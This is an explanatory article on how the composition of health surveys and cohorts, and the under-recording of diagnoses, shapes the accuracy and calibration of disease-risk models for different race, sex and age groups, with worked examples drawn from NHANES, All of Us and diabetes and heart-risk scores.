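# How the make-up of health data affects disease prediction across race, sex and age groups

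## How a disease-risk model is built and scored

A disease-risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a person has a disease, or will develop it, from facts such as age, sex, weight and medical history. Doctors use these models to decide whom to send for a blood test and whom to start on a preventive drug. The models range from short questionnaires that patients can score themselves to large machine-learning systems. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes one such system, Delphi-2M, which forecasts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers trained it on data from 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort.

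Researchers build disease-risk models from health surveys, medical records and cohorts (groups of people followed for years). They look for patterns that distinguish people who are ill from people who are healthy, then apply those patterns to new patients. The data do not include the sexes, age groups, and racial and ethnic groups in equal proportion, and doctors and surveyors do not measure every group equally well. A model can therefore work better for some groups than for others.

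### From survey records to a risk score

*Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults* (Liu, Ssewamala and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to find people who have diabetes without knowing it. The data came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey whose staff interview people at home, then examine them and take blood in a mobile clinic. The model's predictors, meaning the facts it works from, included age, gender, race, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), waist size, family history of diabetes, diet, income and past illnesses.

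The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Liu and colleagues labelled participants as ill if no doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes but at least one blood test crossed a diagnostic threshold, such as a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more. This is looser than medical practice, since the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) requires two abnormal results to diagnose someone without clear symptoms. A label based on laboratory results can therefore still differ from a person's true state of health.

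The final dataset held 11,815 people, 2,256 of them ill. Liu and colleagues put a random 70% into the training data, from which the software works out how the predictors relate to the label. The simplest method they tried was logistic regression, which has this form:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × male + b₃ × BMI + …

The software chooses the numbers b₀, b₁ and so on so that the calculated risks match the labels as closely as possible. In this dataset the ill were on average 60 years old and the healthy 47, and 53% of the ill reported high blood pressure against 29% of the healthy, so greater age and high blood pressure both raise the estimated risk. The best model blended several more flexible methods, but it also produced a risk score from 0 to 1, its estimate of a person's probability of disease. Finally, anyone whose score reached a threshold of 0.249 counted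 as a probable case, whom a clinic would flag for a blood test.

The other 30% of participants formed the test data, which researchers hold back to measure performance because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data. When Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a stricter label of two abnormal tests, the model classified 98.0% of the training participants correctly but only 89.7% of the test participants. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction studies, therefore advises against any overlap between the people used to build or tune a model and those used to evaluate it. Liu and colleagues kept the groups separate when fitting the model but chose the threshold using the test data, which probably inflates their results slightly.

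### Detecting disease and forecasting it

The NHANES model detects disease already present on the day of the examination, while other models forecast disease in people who do not yet have it. In *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2017) used the records of more than eight million English general-practice patients, all free of diabetes at the start, to estimate each person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes over the next ten years.

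The two tasks need different labels. Everyone in the NHANES analysis had a blood test, whereas the label in QDiabetes is a first diagnosis in the general practitioner's records, which misses people who developed diabetes but were never tested. In a forecast, a patient may also change habits or start treatment during the ten years, and so may never develop the predicted disease.

### The four possible results

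A threshold divides people into flagged and not flagged, and each person is either ill or healthy, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, if group A has 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, a model that flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy will flag 80 ill people and 180 healthy people, leaving 20 ill people and 720 healthy people unflagged.

| Group A | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
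| Flagged | 80 true positives | 180 false positives | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 missed cases | 720 true negatives | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has, or will develop, the disease, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. For existing disease, epidemiologists also call this prevalence. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags, 180 of 900, or 20%. A patient with a positive result will want to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are ill, 80 of 260, or 31%. It is low because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one, so even with a lower rate of flagging, more healthy people are flagged (180) than ill people (80).

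In the NHANES test data, the model flagged 482 of 686 ill participants, a sensitivity of 70%, and 270 of 2,828 healthy ones, a false positive rate of just under 10%. Its positive predictive value was 64%, but this would be lower in the general population. Almost 20% of the test participants were ill, partly because Liu and colleagues counted people as healthy only if they had passed all three blood tests, but as ill if they had failed any one. In *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*, Gwira, Fryar and Gu (2024) estimate that 11.3% of US adults have diagnosed diabetes and 4.5% have undiagnosed diabetes, so about 5% of adults without a diagnosis have the disease. At that base rate, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the model's positive predictive value would be about 28%. The American Diabetes Association's questionnaire had an even lower positive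 predictive value when researchers tested it on new groups of people. MDCalc, a reference site for medical calculators, lists it as 10%, with a sensitivity of 72–79%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all people whom a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a disease is rare. Under the stricter label, the model's accuracy was 89.7%. There were 24 healthy participants for every ill one, so a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 96% of the time.

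### What each error costs

A missed case delays care, and untreated diabetes can damage the nerves, kidneys, eyes and heart for years before anyone notices it. A false alarm brings needless tests, expense and worry, though a blood test can usually confirm or rule out diabetes. For other conditions, a false alarm can do far more harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour, where a false positive can mean major surgery for a benign growth.

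Lowering the threshold catches more people who are ill but also flags more who are healthy, so somebody has to decide how many false positives to accept for each extra case detected. Van Calster and colleagues show that the choice of threshold implies this number. At a threshold of 10%, a doctor accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive; in general the number is (1 − threshold) / threshold. England's National Health Service offers a blood test to people whose ten-year QDiabetes risk is 5.6% or more, which means accepting up to about 17. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland believe this threshold was set low mainly to avoid missing cases, and it is easy to defend because the next step is only a blood test.

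Liu and colleagues chose the NHANES model's threshold of 0.249 to maximise the F1 score, which averages sensitivity and positive predictive value without factoring in harm. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and only F1 failed both of their criteria for a sound measure.

### Ranking people and getting the risk right

Researchers also judge the risk scores before applying a threshold. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every ill person ranks above every healthy one. The NHANES model reached an AUC of 0.909.

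The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although using those estimates would mean advising against major surgery for women almost certain to have cancer. The AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the disease. Suppose that three patients have true risks of 5%, 10% and 15%, and that a model doubles them to 10%, 20% and 30%. The order is still correct, but a clinic with a threshold of 20% would flag two of the three patients, when correct estimates would have flagged none.

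Errors of this kind are common when a model is used in a new population. In *HbA1c comparable to fasting glucose in the external validation*, Royce, Cronjé and colleagues (2024) tested several diabetes scores on Black South Africans. The American Diabetes Association's score and the African Diabetes Risk Score, developed in Tanzania, Senegal and Guinea, ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77. But the American score predicted 6.4 times the actual number of cases, while the African score predicted only 15 cases for every 100 actual cases. The 6.4 figure is based on just 49 cases, too few to estimate the size of the error with any confidence.

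*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) compared two US formulas for ten-year heart disease risk, the older pooled cohort equations and their intended replacement, PREVENT, in 298,276 Californian patients. The two ranked patients by risk about equally well, but the older formula substantially overstated risk in every racial and ethnic group. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, Chinese men had about 35% fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events than the pooled cohort equations predicted and 29% more than PREVENT predicted, though the two formulas ranked the men almost identically.

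Part of the overestimation of risk in American patients may be due to treatment with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* separates patients who took statins from those who did not. Among the untreated, the older PCE formula came close to the observed risk at most levels, while PREVENT underestimated it. A model's calibration therefore depends on whether it is meant to predict patients' risk under current treatment or their risk without statins.

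### Race, ethnicity and sex as recorded

These datasets record age as a nearly exact number, but race, ethnicity and sex as categories that someone selects. The online diabetes risk test from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Could You Have Prediabetes?*, asks people which race or ethnicity "best describes" them and whether they are a man or a woman. Liu and colleagues used two categories for sex, male and female, and four for race and ethnicity, the last of which was "other". QDiabetes has nine ethnic categories and a separate formula for each sex.

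Broad racial categories hide differences in a model's accuracy. When Yan and colleagues divided their Asian patients by region of origin, PREVENT's predicted risk of cardiovascular disease was 1.23 times the observed risk in Japanese patients and 1.54 times in Chinese patients. They classed people who reported more than one race as "other" because there were too few of them to analyse. Race was missing from the records of 6% of the patients.

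A patient's recorded sex or race helps a model predict diabetes because it stands in for social and biological factors that the data do not contain. The CDC's test gives men an extra point, and CDC's *How Your Test is Scored* explains that more men than women have undiagnosed diabetes, possibly because men see a doctor less regularly. If so, the point stands in for missed check-ups, but a man who goes every year gets it too. Race is likewise associated with employment, neighbourhood and type of health insurance, as the health-policy organisation KFF notes in *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026). Race is also a crude guide to biology. About 11% of Black Americans carry a gene variant that can lower the result of a common blood test for diabetes, so knowing a patient's race is little help in telling whether that patient has the variant. The American Diabetes Association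 warns against using race as a proxy for genetic differences that are not yet well understood.

Researchers can calculate all the measures above separately for each group, and the results can differ widely. KFF cites a suicide-prediction model that detected 62% of suicides among White patients and 10% among Black patients, a gap that a single sensitivity figure for all patients would have hidden. Researchers disagree about which gaps are unfair and have proposed several criteria for comparing groups. The first question, though, is why one model, applied in the same way to everyone, can miss more ill people in one group than in another, or raise more false alarms among healthy people.

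## Who is in health surveys and cohorts

The make-up of the data can cause a model's errors to differ between groups before anyone has chosen a method or a threshold. Three separate faults can occur:

- A group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population.
- The number of people from the group is too small to give reliable results, whatever their share.
- The members of the group who take part are unlike those who do not, for instance because they are healthier or better insured.

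A dataset can underrepresent a group, include too few of its members, or include members who are unlike the rest of the group, and any of these faults can occur without the others. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the population. It might make up only 2% of a cohort of 500,000 people, but that is still 10,000 people, plenty for studying a common disease. A survey of 1,000 people could match the population exactly and include just 40 members of the group, perhaps five of them with diabetes. In both cases, the members who joined might be healthier than the rest of the group.

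Testing a model on one demographic group can require more than a thousand people. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) estimated the number needed for software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points for each sex, researchers need about 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If one patient in ten has the disease, they need to test about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues examined, 14 may be too small.

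### How people enter NHANES

Nobody can volunteer for NHANES, the survey on which Liu and colleagues trained their diabetes model. Its staff choose participants at random, in stages. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Supporting Statement B* (2025), a filing by the part of CDC that runs the survey, gives the plan for 2025–2026:

1. From almost 2,400 areas covering the country, statisticians draw 40 and assign 20 to each year.
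2. In each area they draw 12 small neighbourhoods.
3. In each neighbourhood they draw about 45 addresses, which makes 10,753 a year.
4. An interviewer visits each address and lists the people who live there, and a computer program selects up to three of them.

The survey covers only civilians living outside institutions, so it excludes prisoners, nursing-home residents and active-duty military personnel. Its data on very old people therefore come from those well enough to live at home.

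Oversampling gives some people a higher chance of selection than others, so that researchers have more members of smaller groups to study. An area or neighbourhood is more likely to be selected if many Black people, children or people aged 65 and over live there, and statisticians sort addresses by whether a Black person or a child probably lives at each. Chances also differ within a household. In one example household of four, a three-year-old has a 93% chance of selection and a 36-year-old has a 58% chance.

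The table below compares the examinations planned for each year, from *Sample Design Tables 2025-2026*, with the population. The last column is each group's population divided by its number of examinations.

| Group | Share of population | Share of examinations | Examinations | People per examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.6% | 21.5% | 1,075 | 35,500 |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 23.5% | 1,175 | 52,700 |
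| Everyone else | 69.5% | 55.0% | 2,750 | 82,800 |
| Under 18 | 22.3% | 33.5% | 1,676 | 43,700 |
| 18–64 | 61.0% | 50.5% | 2,525 | 79,200 |
| 65 and over | 16.7% | 16.0% | 800 | 68,400 |

Black people's share of the examinations is almost twice their share of the population. People aged 65 and over have a slightly smaller share of the examinations than of the population, although the National Center also describes them as oversampled. Older people are more likely to be selected than working-age adults but less likely than children.

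The groups that NHANES oversamples change over time. From 2011 they included Hispanic, Black and Asian people, White people on low incomes, and White people aged 80 and over, according to the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's page *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*. When the survey resumed after the COVID-19 pandemic, in August 2021, its designers oversampled by age but not by race. As a result, some estimates for demographic groups may be less precise, according to CDC's *Overview of Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Sample (NHANES August 2021–August 2023)*. Asian people are not on the list for 2025–2026 either, and the table includes them under "everyone else".

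The National Center for Health Statistics expects that, even with oversampling, groups defined by sex, race and age together may be too small to analyse. It also expects separate estimates for Asian men and Asian women to be usable only for some conditions. For rarer diseases, researchers have to combine several rounds of the survey.

### People who refuse

Random selection does not guarantee a representative sample, because people can decline. In 1988–1994, 78% of those selected for NHANES took the examination, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*. In 2017–2018, 49% did. For 2025, the survey's planners expect that 70% of households will answer the first questions at the door, that 56.3% of the people then selected will give an interview, and that 85% of those interviewed will take the examination. Multiplied together,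 these rates give an expected overall response rate of 33.5% for the examination.

Response also varies with age. CDC's *Unweighted Response Rates for NHANES August 2021* reports response by age and sex. In one group of 693 people of the same sex aged 80 or over, 292 were interviewed and 180 were examined. After adjusting for households that did not answer the initial questions at the door, the examination rate was 17.0%, compared with 27.4% for people of that sex in their sixties. If the people aged 80 or over who were not examined were frailer than those who were, a model trained on the results would underestimate disease at that age.

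### How survey weights work

A survey weight is the number of people in the population that each respondent represents. To calculate it, statisticians first divide one by the person's chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 40,000 chance starts with a weight of 40,000. They then raise participants' weights to make up for people who refused, and adjust all the weights until the totals by age, sex, race and other characteristics match census figures.

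In the 2025–2026 plan, 1,075 Black participants stand for 38.2 million people, an average weight of about 35,500. The other 3,925 participants stand for 289.8 million, an average of about 73,800. Suppose that 24% of the Black participants and 12% of the others have a certain disease. Without weights, the estimate for the whole population is

(258 + 471) / 5,000 = 14.6%

With weights, it is

(258 × 35,500 + 471 × 73,800) / 328 million = 13.4%

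The unweighted figure is too high because the survey includes extra people from the group with more disease.

Weights correct a group's share of the data, but a group with 40 members still has only 40 after weighting. Weights also do not fully correct for differences between the people who took part and those who refused. Suppose that 20 of 100 selected people are ill, and that 5 of the ill and 40 of the healthy take part. The rate among participants is 5 in 45, or 11%. Weighting each participant by 100/45 brings the total back to 100 people, but the estimated rate is still 11%, while the true rate is 20%. Statisticians can correct this only if they have information linked to illness, such as age or neighbourhood, about the people who refused.

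The National Center for Health Statistics checks whether some groups are more likely than others to take part in its National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). For the 2021–2023 data, it added separate weights for blood tests because some kinds of participants were more likely than others to give blood. For 2025–2026, it requires its contractor to compare participants with census data on education, income, marital status and health insurance.

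### Training a model without the weights

Most machine-learning software counts every person in the training data equally. To use survey weights, it has to multiply each person's contribution to the fit by their weight. With the average weights in the table, a participant from the "everyone else" group would count 2.3 times as much as a Black participant.

Ignoring the weights does no harm if the model's predictors cover everything that affected both selection and disease. In the example above, a model that includes race will estimate a risk of 24% for Black people and 12% for others, with or without weights. A model with no information about race or anything associated with it must give everyone the same risk, which is 14.6% without weights and 13.4% with them. The weighted figure is correct for the whole population but further from the true rate for Black people. When a model leaves out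 an important predictor, weighting removes the extra influence that oversampling gave the smaller group.

In *Machine learning models for chronic disease risks using complex survey data*, Kim, Rogers and Wang (2026) tested how much survey weights matter. They trained models to identify adults with hypertension (high blood pressure) or diabetes, using NHANES data on 6,024 people from 2007–2012, and tested them on 1,926 people from 2013–2014. White people made up 47% of the training data, Black people 19% and Mexican Americans 16%.

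Kim and colleagues used four learning methods. Lasso and elastic net are forms of logistic regression that drop weak predictors. Random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Because only 12% of the training participants had diabetes, they randomly removed people without diabetes until half of those left had it. That left 1,452 people to train the diabetes models and 418 to test them.

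They fitted each model with and without weights. They also calculated a weighted AUC, which estimates how well a model would rank people in the whole population rather than in the sample.

| Disease and method | Trained without weights: ordinary AUC | Trained with weights: ordinary AUC | Trained with weights: weighted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, lasso | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.829 |
| Hypertension, elastic net | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
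| Hypertension, XGBoost | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.795 |
| Hypertension, random forest | 0.823 | 0.822 | 0.821 |
| Diabetes, lasso | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| Diabetes, elastic net | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.842 |
| Diabetes, XGBoost | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.796 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.828 | 0.817 | 0.830 |

Most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the weighted AUC of the diabetes lasso model runs from 0.804 to 0.877. XGBoost changed the most. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because it concentrates on people it has misclassified, some of whom have very large weights.

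If the weighted AUC is taken as correct, the ordinary AUC of the weighted models was slightly too high for hypertension and too low for diabetes. But when Kim and colleagues used a different method to choose which healthy people to discard, the ordinary AUC was too high for two of the four diabetes models.

For the models trained without weights, Kim and colleagues report weighted and ordinary AUCs that are identical to three decimal places, so they apparently did not apply the survey weights when scoring those models. Their results therefore do not settle whether training with or without weights works better for the US population, but they suggest that the choice matters little for ranking people by risk of two well-studied diseases when the model has dozens of predictors. Kim and colleagues think weights could matter more for diseases whose causes are less well understood, since important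 predictors are more likely to be missing. They advise developers to fit models with and without weights and, at the least, to use weights when measuring performance.

They give no results by race or sex, so they don't show how weights affect differences between groups. The AUC also does not measure calibration, and the example of 14.6% and 13.4% suggests that weights would affect calibration most.

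### Telephone surveys and regional cohorts

The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) is far larger than NHANES. State health departments, working with CDC, call randomly chosen landline and mobile numbers and interview more than 400,000 adults a year, so a group that makes up 1% of respondents has about 4,000 members. Interviewers do not examine respondents or take blood, so the data include only illnesses that people know about and mention. The survey also misses people who do not answer calls from strangers. As in NHANES, statisticians weight the answers to match the population by age, sex, race and other characteristics, but this cannot fully correct for differences in health between those who answer and those who do not.

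Older formulas for predicting heart disease come from cohorts that researchers recruited in particular places. The best known, the Framingham Heart Study, began in 1948 with 5,209 residents of one Massachusetts town, almost all of them White. By following the same people for decades, researchers can measure who later has a heart attack, which they cannot do with a single survey. But weighting cannot represent a group that the cohort did not include. The pooled cohort equations combined data from Framingham and other US cohorts that included Black participants. They have separate formulas for Black and White patients but none for Asian or Hispanic patients.

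### Volunteer cohorts

UK Biobank, which supplied the training data for Delphi-2M, invited about nine million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its assessment centres. About 500,000 of them, or roughly one in eighteen, joined between 2006 and 2010. About 95% of participants are White. The cohort is large enough that even the smaller ethnic groups number in the thousands, but participants in every group are volunteers, who tend to be healthier than the general population. Researchers call this the healthy volunteer effect.

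All of Us, a cohort run by the US National Institutes of Health, also depends on volunteers, but its staff make a special effort to recruit groups that earlier research neglected. In *Prevalence of Risk Factors and Established Cardiovascular Disease Among All of Us*, Yang, Admassu and colleagues (2025) compared 413,457 of its adult participants with weighted NHANES estimates for the US population. Participants can fill in a questionnaire about their medical history, allow access to their medical records, or do both, and the study also looked at each of these three groups.

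| | US adults (NHANES, weighted) | All of Us, everyone | All of Us, questionnaire | All of Us, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9,683 | 413,457 | 185,232 | 287,012 |
| Mean age | 47.5 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 57.6 |
| Aged 65 or over | 20.4% | 35.5% | 41.1% | 38.0% |
| Women | 51.8% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 60.1% |
| White | 62.2% | 53.8% | 69.7% | 52.4% |
| Black | 11.5% | 18.6% | 9.1% | 19.9% |
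| Hispanic | 16.3% | 15.6% | 9.3% | 16.6% |
| Asian | 6.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

Black people's share of the whole cohort is well above their share of the population. But 58% of White participants filled in the medical history questionnaire, compared with 27% of Hispanic and 22% of Black participants, so Black people are under-represented in the questionnaire data. The people who filled it in were also better off than US adults overall. Only 3% had no health insurance, compared with 13% of US adults, and 83% had more than 12 years of education, compared with 60%.

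The questionnaire group still includes 16,918 Black participants, far more than NHANES. The sample is large enough, but its members differ from Black Americans in general. Among them, 19.2% reported diabetes and 42.2% reported hypertension, compared with 12.5% and 39% of Black adults in NHANES. White participants reported less disease than White adults in NHANES, so the gap in disease rates between Black and White people is wider in this cohort than in the country. The cause is unclear because Yang and colleagues did not adjust for age within racial groups. Black participants were older than Black adults in NHANES (mean age 56.5 versus 45.3), which could explain their higher rates, but White participants were older than White Americans by a similar margin and still reported less disease.

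Women in the questionnaire group reported less heart disease and fewer related conditions than US women, while men in the group reported more than US men. Age probably explains part of this difference, because the men were on average 15 years older than US men and the women only 8 years older than US women.

The results also depend on which part of the cohort a researcher uses. Almost every condition was more common among the participants with medical records than in NHANES. Yang and colleagues suggest that these participants may see doctors more often, and that diagnosis codes do not always match people's own answers.

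A model trained on an unusually healthy cohort can still be accurate. If a 60-year-old woman with a given weight and blood pressure has the same risk whether or not she volunteers, a model can learn that risk from volunteers alone. Predictions can be wrong when volunteers differ from other people in ways that the predictors do not capture. For example, if volunteers eat better than other people of the same age and weight, and the model has no data on diet, it will underestimate risk for everyone else. The size of the error will differ between groups if volunteers are less typical of some groups than of others.

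### Staff cuts at US statistical agencies

On October 10, 2025, all eight civilian employees of the NHANES planning branch, which designs the survey's sample, received layoff notices, as Axios reported in *HHS recalls laid-off health statistics staff* (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services later withdrew the notices, according to NutraIngredients' *HHS brings back NHANES staff for public health* (2025). The National Center for Health Statistics had already lost 10% of its staff by that September, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

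The association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that federal statistical agencies had substantially fewer staff but that most were still publishing data regularly. CDC as a whole, which had cut 30% of its workforce, was slow to hire replacements, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The health-data centre SHADAC (2025) noted that the National Health Interview Survey, another large federal survey, is replacing its quarterly estimates with two releases a year.

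### What a buyer can learn about a model's data

A hospital choosing a model would want to know which groups were in its training and test data. For AI devices in the United States, the main official source is the summary that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it allows a product onto the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared up to July 2023 and reports that 95.5% had no published information on the demographics of the patients studied and 91.3% had no published assessment of bias. The FDA may have received information that it did not publish.

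Reporting has since improved from a very low level. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. The summaries gave patients' sex for 43.5% of the devices and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%, up from 3.6% for devices authorised between 1995 and 2023.

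Walston and colleagues found 545 published studies that tested commercial radiology software on new patients. In 392 of these studies, the researchers gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but they also gave the software's results for each group in only 77. Only eight studies included both for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were no more likely than older ones to include results by group, and funding from the manufacturer made no detectable difference.

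Walston and colleagues calculate how low sensitivity could be for one group of patients when a chest X-ray product has an average sensitivity of 84%. If women are 47% of the ill patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, which would happen if the software caught every ill man. For a group that makes up 14% of the ill patients, it could be zero. These are arithmetical limits rather than likely values, but the published average alone does not rule them out.

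Other reviews have found similar gaps. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports that 12 of 24 FDA-cleared devices for dementia had no public information on their training or test data. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no published results by age, sex or ethnicity for any product approved in Japan.

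Most of this evidence concerns image analysis. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 AI devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Buyers know more about risk calculators such as QDiabetes and PREVENT, because their developers described the cohorts in journals.

STANDING Together, an international group of researchers, patients and regulators, has published voluntary recommendations for closing these gaps. It asks creators of health datasets to state which groups are included and which are missing, and asks developers to report how well their models work in each group. The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers of these systems must use data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used and, where appropriate,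 tell buyers how well it performs for specific groups. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

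## When illness is recorded less accurately in some groups

A model can make inaccurate predictions even when its training data matches the population exactly, because it learns from recorded diagnoses and not from people's true state of health. If doctors miss more cases in one group than in another, that group looks healthier in the records than it is. A larger sample does not help, because the new records have the same fault.

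### Two definitions of diabetes

Surveys identify diabetes mainly by asking people whether a doctor or other health professional has ever told them they have it, or by testing their blood. NHANES does both, so researchers can use it to count people who have diabetes without knowing it. Gwira and colleagues counted people as undiagnosed if they reported no diagnosis but had a fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL or an HbA1c of at least 6.5%. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, that has glucose attached.

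People with diagnosed disease differ from people with undiagnosed disease. *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* (Hu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,104 NHANES participants with diagnosed diabetes and 429 with undiagnosed diabetes from 2017–2023. Of the undiagnosed, 15% had no health insurance, compared with 5.5% of the diagnosed. The undiagnosed also had milder disease, with a median HbA1c of 6.5%, compared with 7.0% in the diagnosed.

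People with diagnosed diabetes had lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol, with a median of 87 mg/dL, compared with 109 for those with undiagnosed diabetes and 108 for people without diabetes. This is probably because doctors prescribe statins to many patients after diagnosing them. A model trained on diagnoses could therefore learn to treat low LDL as a sign of diabetes, which would not help it find undiagnosed cases.

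The latest national totals are 29.1 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes and 11 million with undiagnosed diabetes, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes*, which takes them from a January 2026 CDC report. An earlier edition of CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report* breaks down diabetes by race, sex and age for January 2017 to March 2020. The last column below is the undiagnosed percentage divided by the total.

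| Adults | Diagnosed | Undiagnosed | Total | Share of cases undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.0% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 20% |
| Black | 12.7% | 4.7% | 17.4% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 11.1% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 28% |
| Asian | 11.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| Men | 12.6% | 2.8% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Women | 10.2% | 3.9% | 14.1% | 28% |
| 18–44 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 40% |
| 45–64 | 14.5% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 24% |
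| 65 and over | 24.4% | 4.7% | 29.2% | 16% |

The last column matters most for a model trained on diagnoses. Undiagnosed diabetes is more common among older people, but doctors have diagnosed a larger share of older people's cases. White and Asian adults have almost the same rate of diagnosed diabetes (11.0% and 11.3%), but the gap is about three percentage points when blood tests are included.

The pattern by age is the most reliable. Gwira and colleagues' figures for 2021–2023 also show that the share of diabetes cases that are undiagnosed falls with age, from 36% at ages 20–39 to 25% at 60 and over. The pattern by sex is not stable. The American Heart Association's *2026 Statistics Update* (2026) puts undiagnosed diabetes in 2021–2023 at 4.1% of men and 2.9% of women, whereas earlier figures were higher for women. Gwira and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes.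 The overall rate for those years is 3.5% in the *Update* and 4.5% in Gwira and colleagues' figures, a difference almost as large as the *Update*'s gap between men and women.

The evidence on race is mixed too. Hu and colleagues found that the share of White people was similar among the diagnosed (55%) and the undiagnosed (53%), as was the share of Black people (14% and 16%). Asian people made up a smaller share of the undiagnosed than of the diagnosed, which conflicts with the CDC figures, but only 17 of the undiagnosed participants were Asian. The newest data are too imprecise to help much. After NHANES stopped oversampling by race, the 95% confidence interval for total diabetes prevalence among Black adults in 2021–2023 ran from 15.3% to 33.9%.

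### Equal illness, unequal risk scores

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 150 with diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in group A and 60% of those in group B. This gap is close to the one in the table between people aged 65 and over and people under 45.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 150 | 150 |
| Diagnosed, so labelled ill | 120 | 90 |
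| Undiagnosed, so labelled healthy | 30 | 60 |
| Base rate in the records | 12% | 9% |
| True base rate | 15% | 15% |

A model calibrated to these records within each group predicts an average risk of 12% in group A and 9% in group B, although the groups are equally ill. If a clinic offers a blood test to anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, a typical member of group A gets the test and an equally ill member of group B does not. People in group B then remain undiagnosed, and the next version of the model may be trained on records with the same gap.

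Even without data on which group a person belongs to, the model can learn the difference from anything associated with both group and diagnosis, such as type of insurance or number of doctor visits. A model with no such information would give both groups an average risk of 10.5%, which is too low for both.

### Why an audit can miss the error

Researchers usually check a model for bias by comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes in each group. In the example, they would find nothing wrong, because the predicted rates of 12% and 9% match the recorded rates. The model learned from the same labels that researchers use to check it.

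An audit can also make a fair model look biased. Suppose another model flags 80% of people with diabetes and 10% of people without it in both groups, and flags diagnosed and undiagnosed people equally often. In each group it flags 120 ill people and 85 healthy ones. But the auditors also count flagged people with undiagnosed diabetes as false positives. There are 24 of them in group A and 48 in group B, so the number of false positives rises from 85 to 109 in group A and to 133 in group B.

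| | True value, both groups | Group A, from records | Group B, from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 47% | 35% |

The model finds more people in group B whose illness doctors have missed, and these people are wrongly counted as false alarms. Raising group B's threshold to equalise the false positive rates would leave more of its cases undetected.

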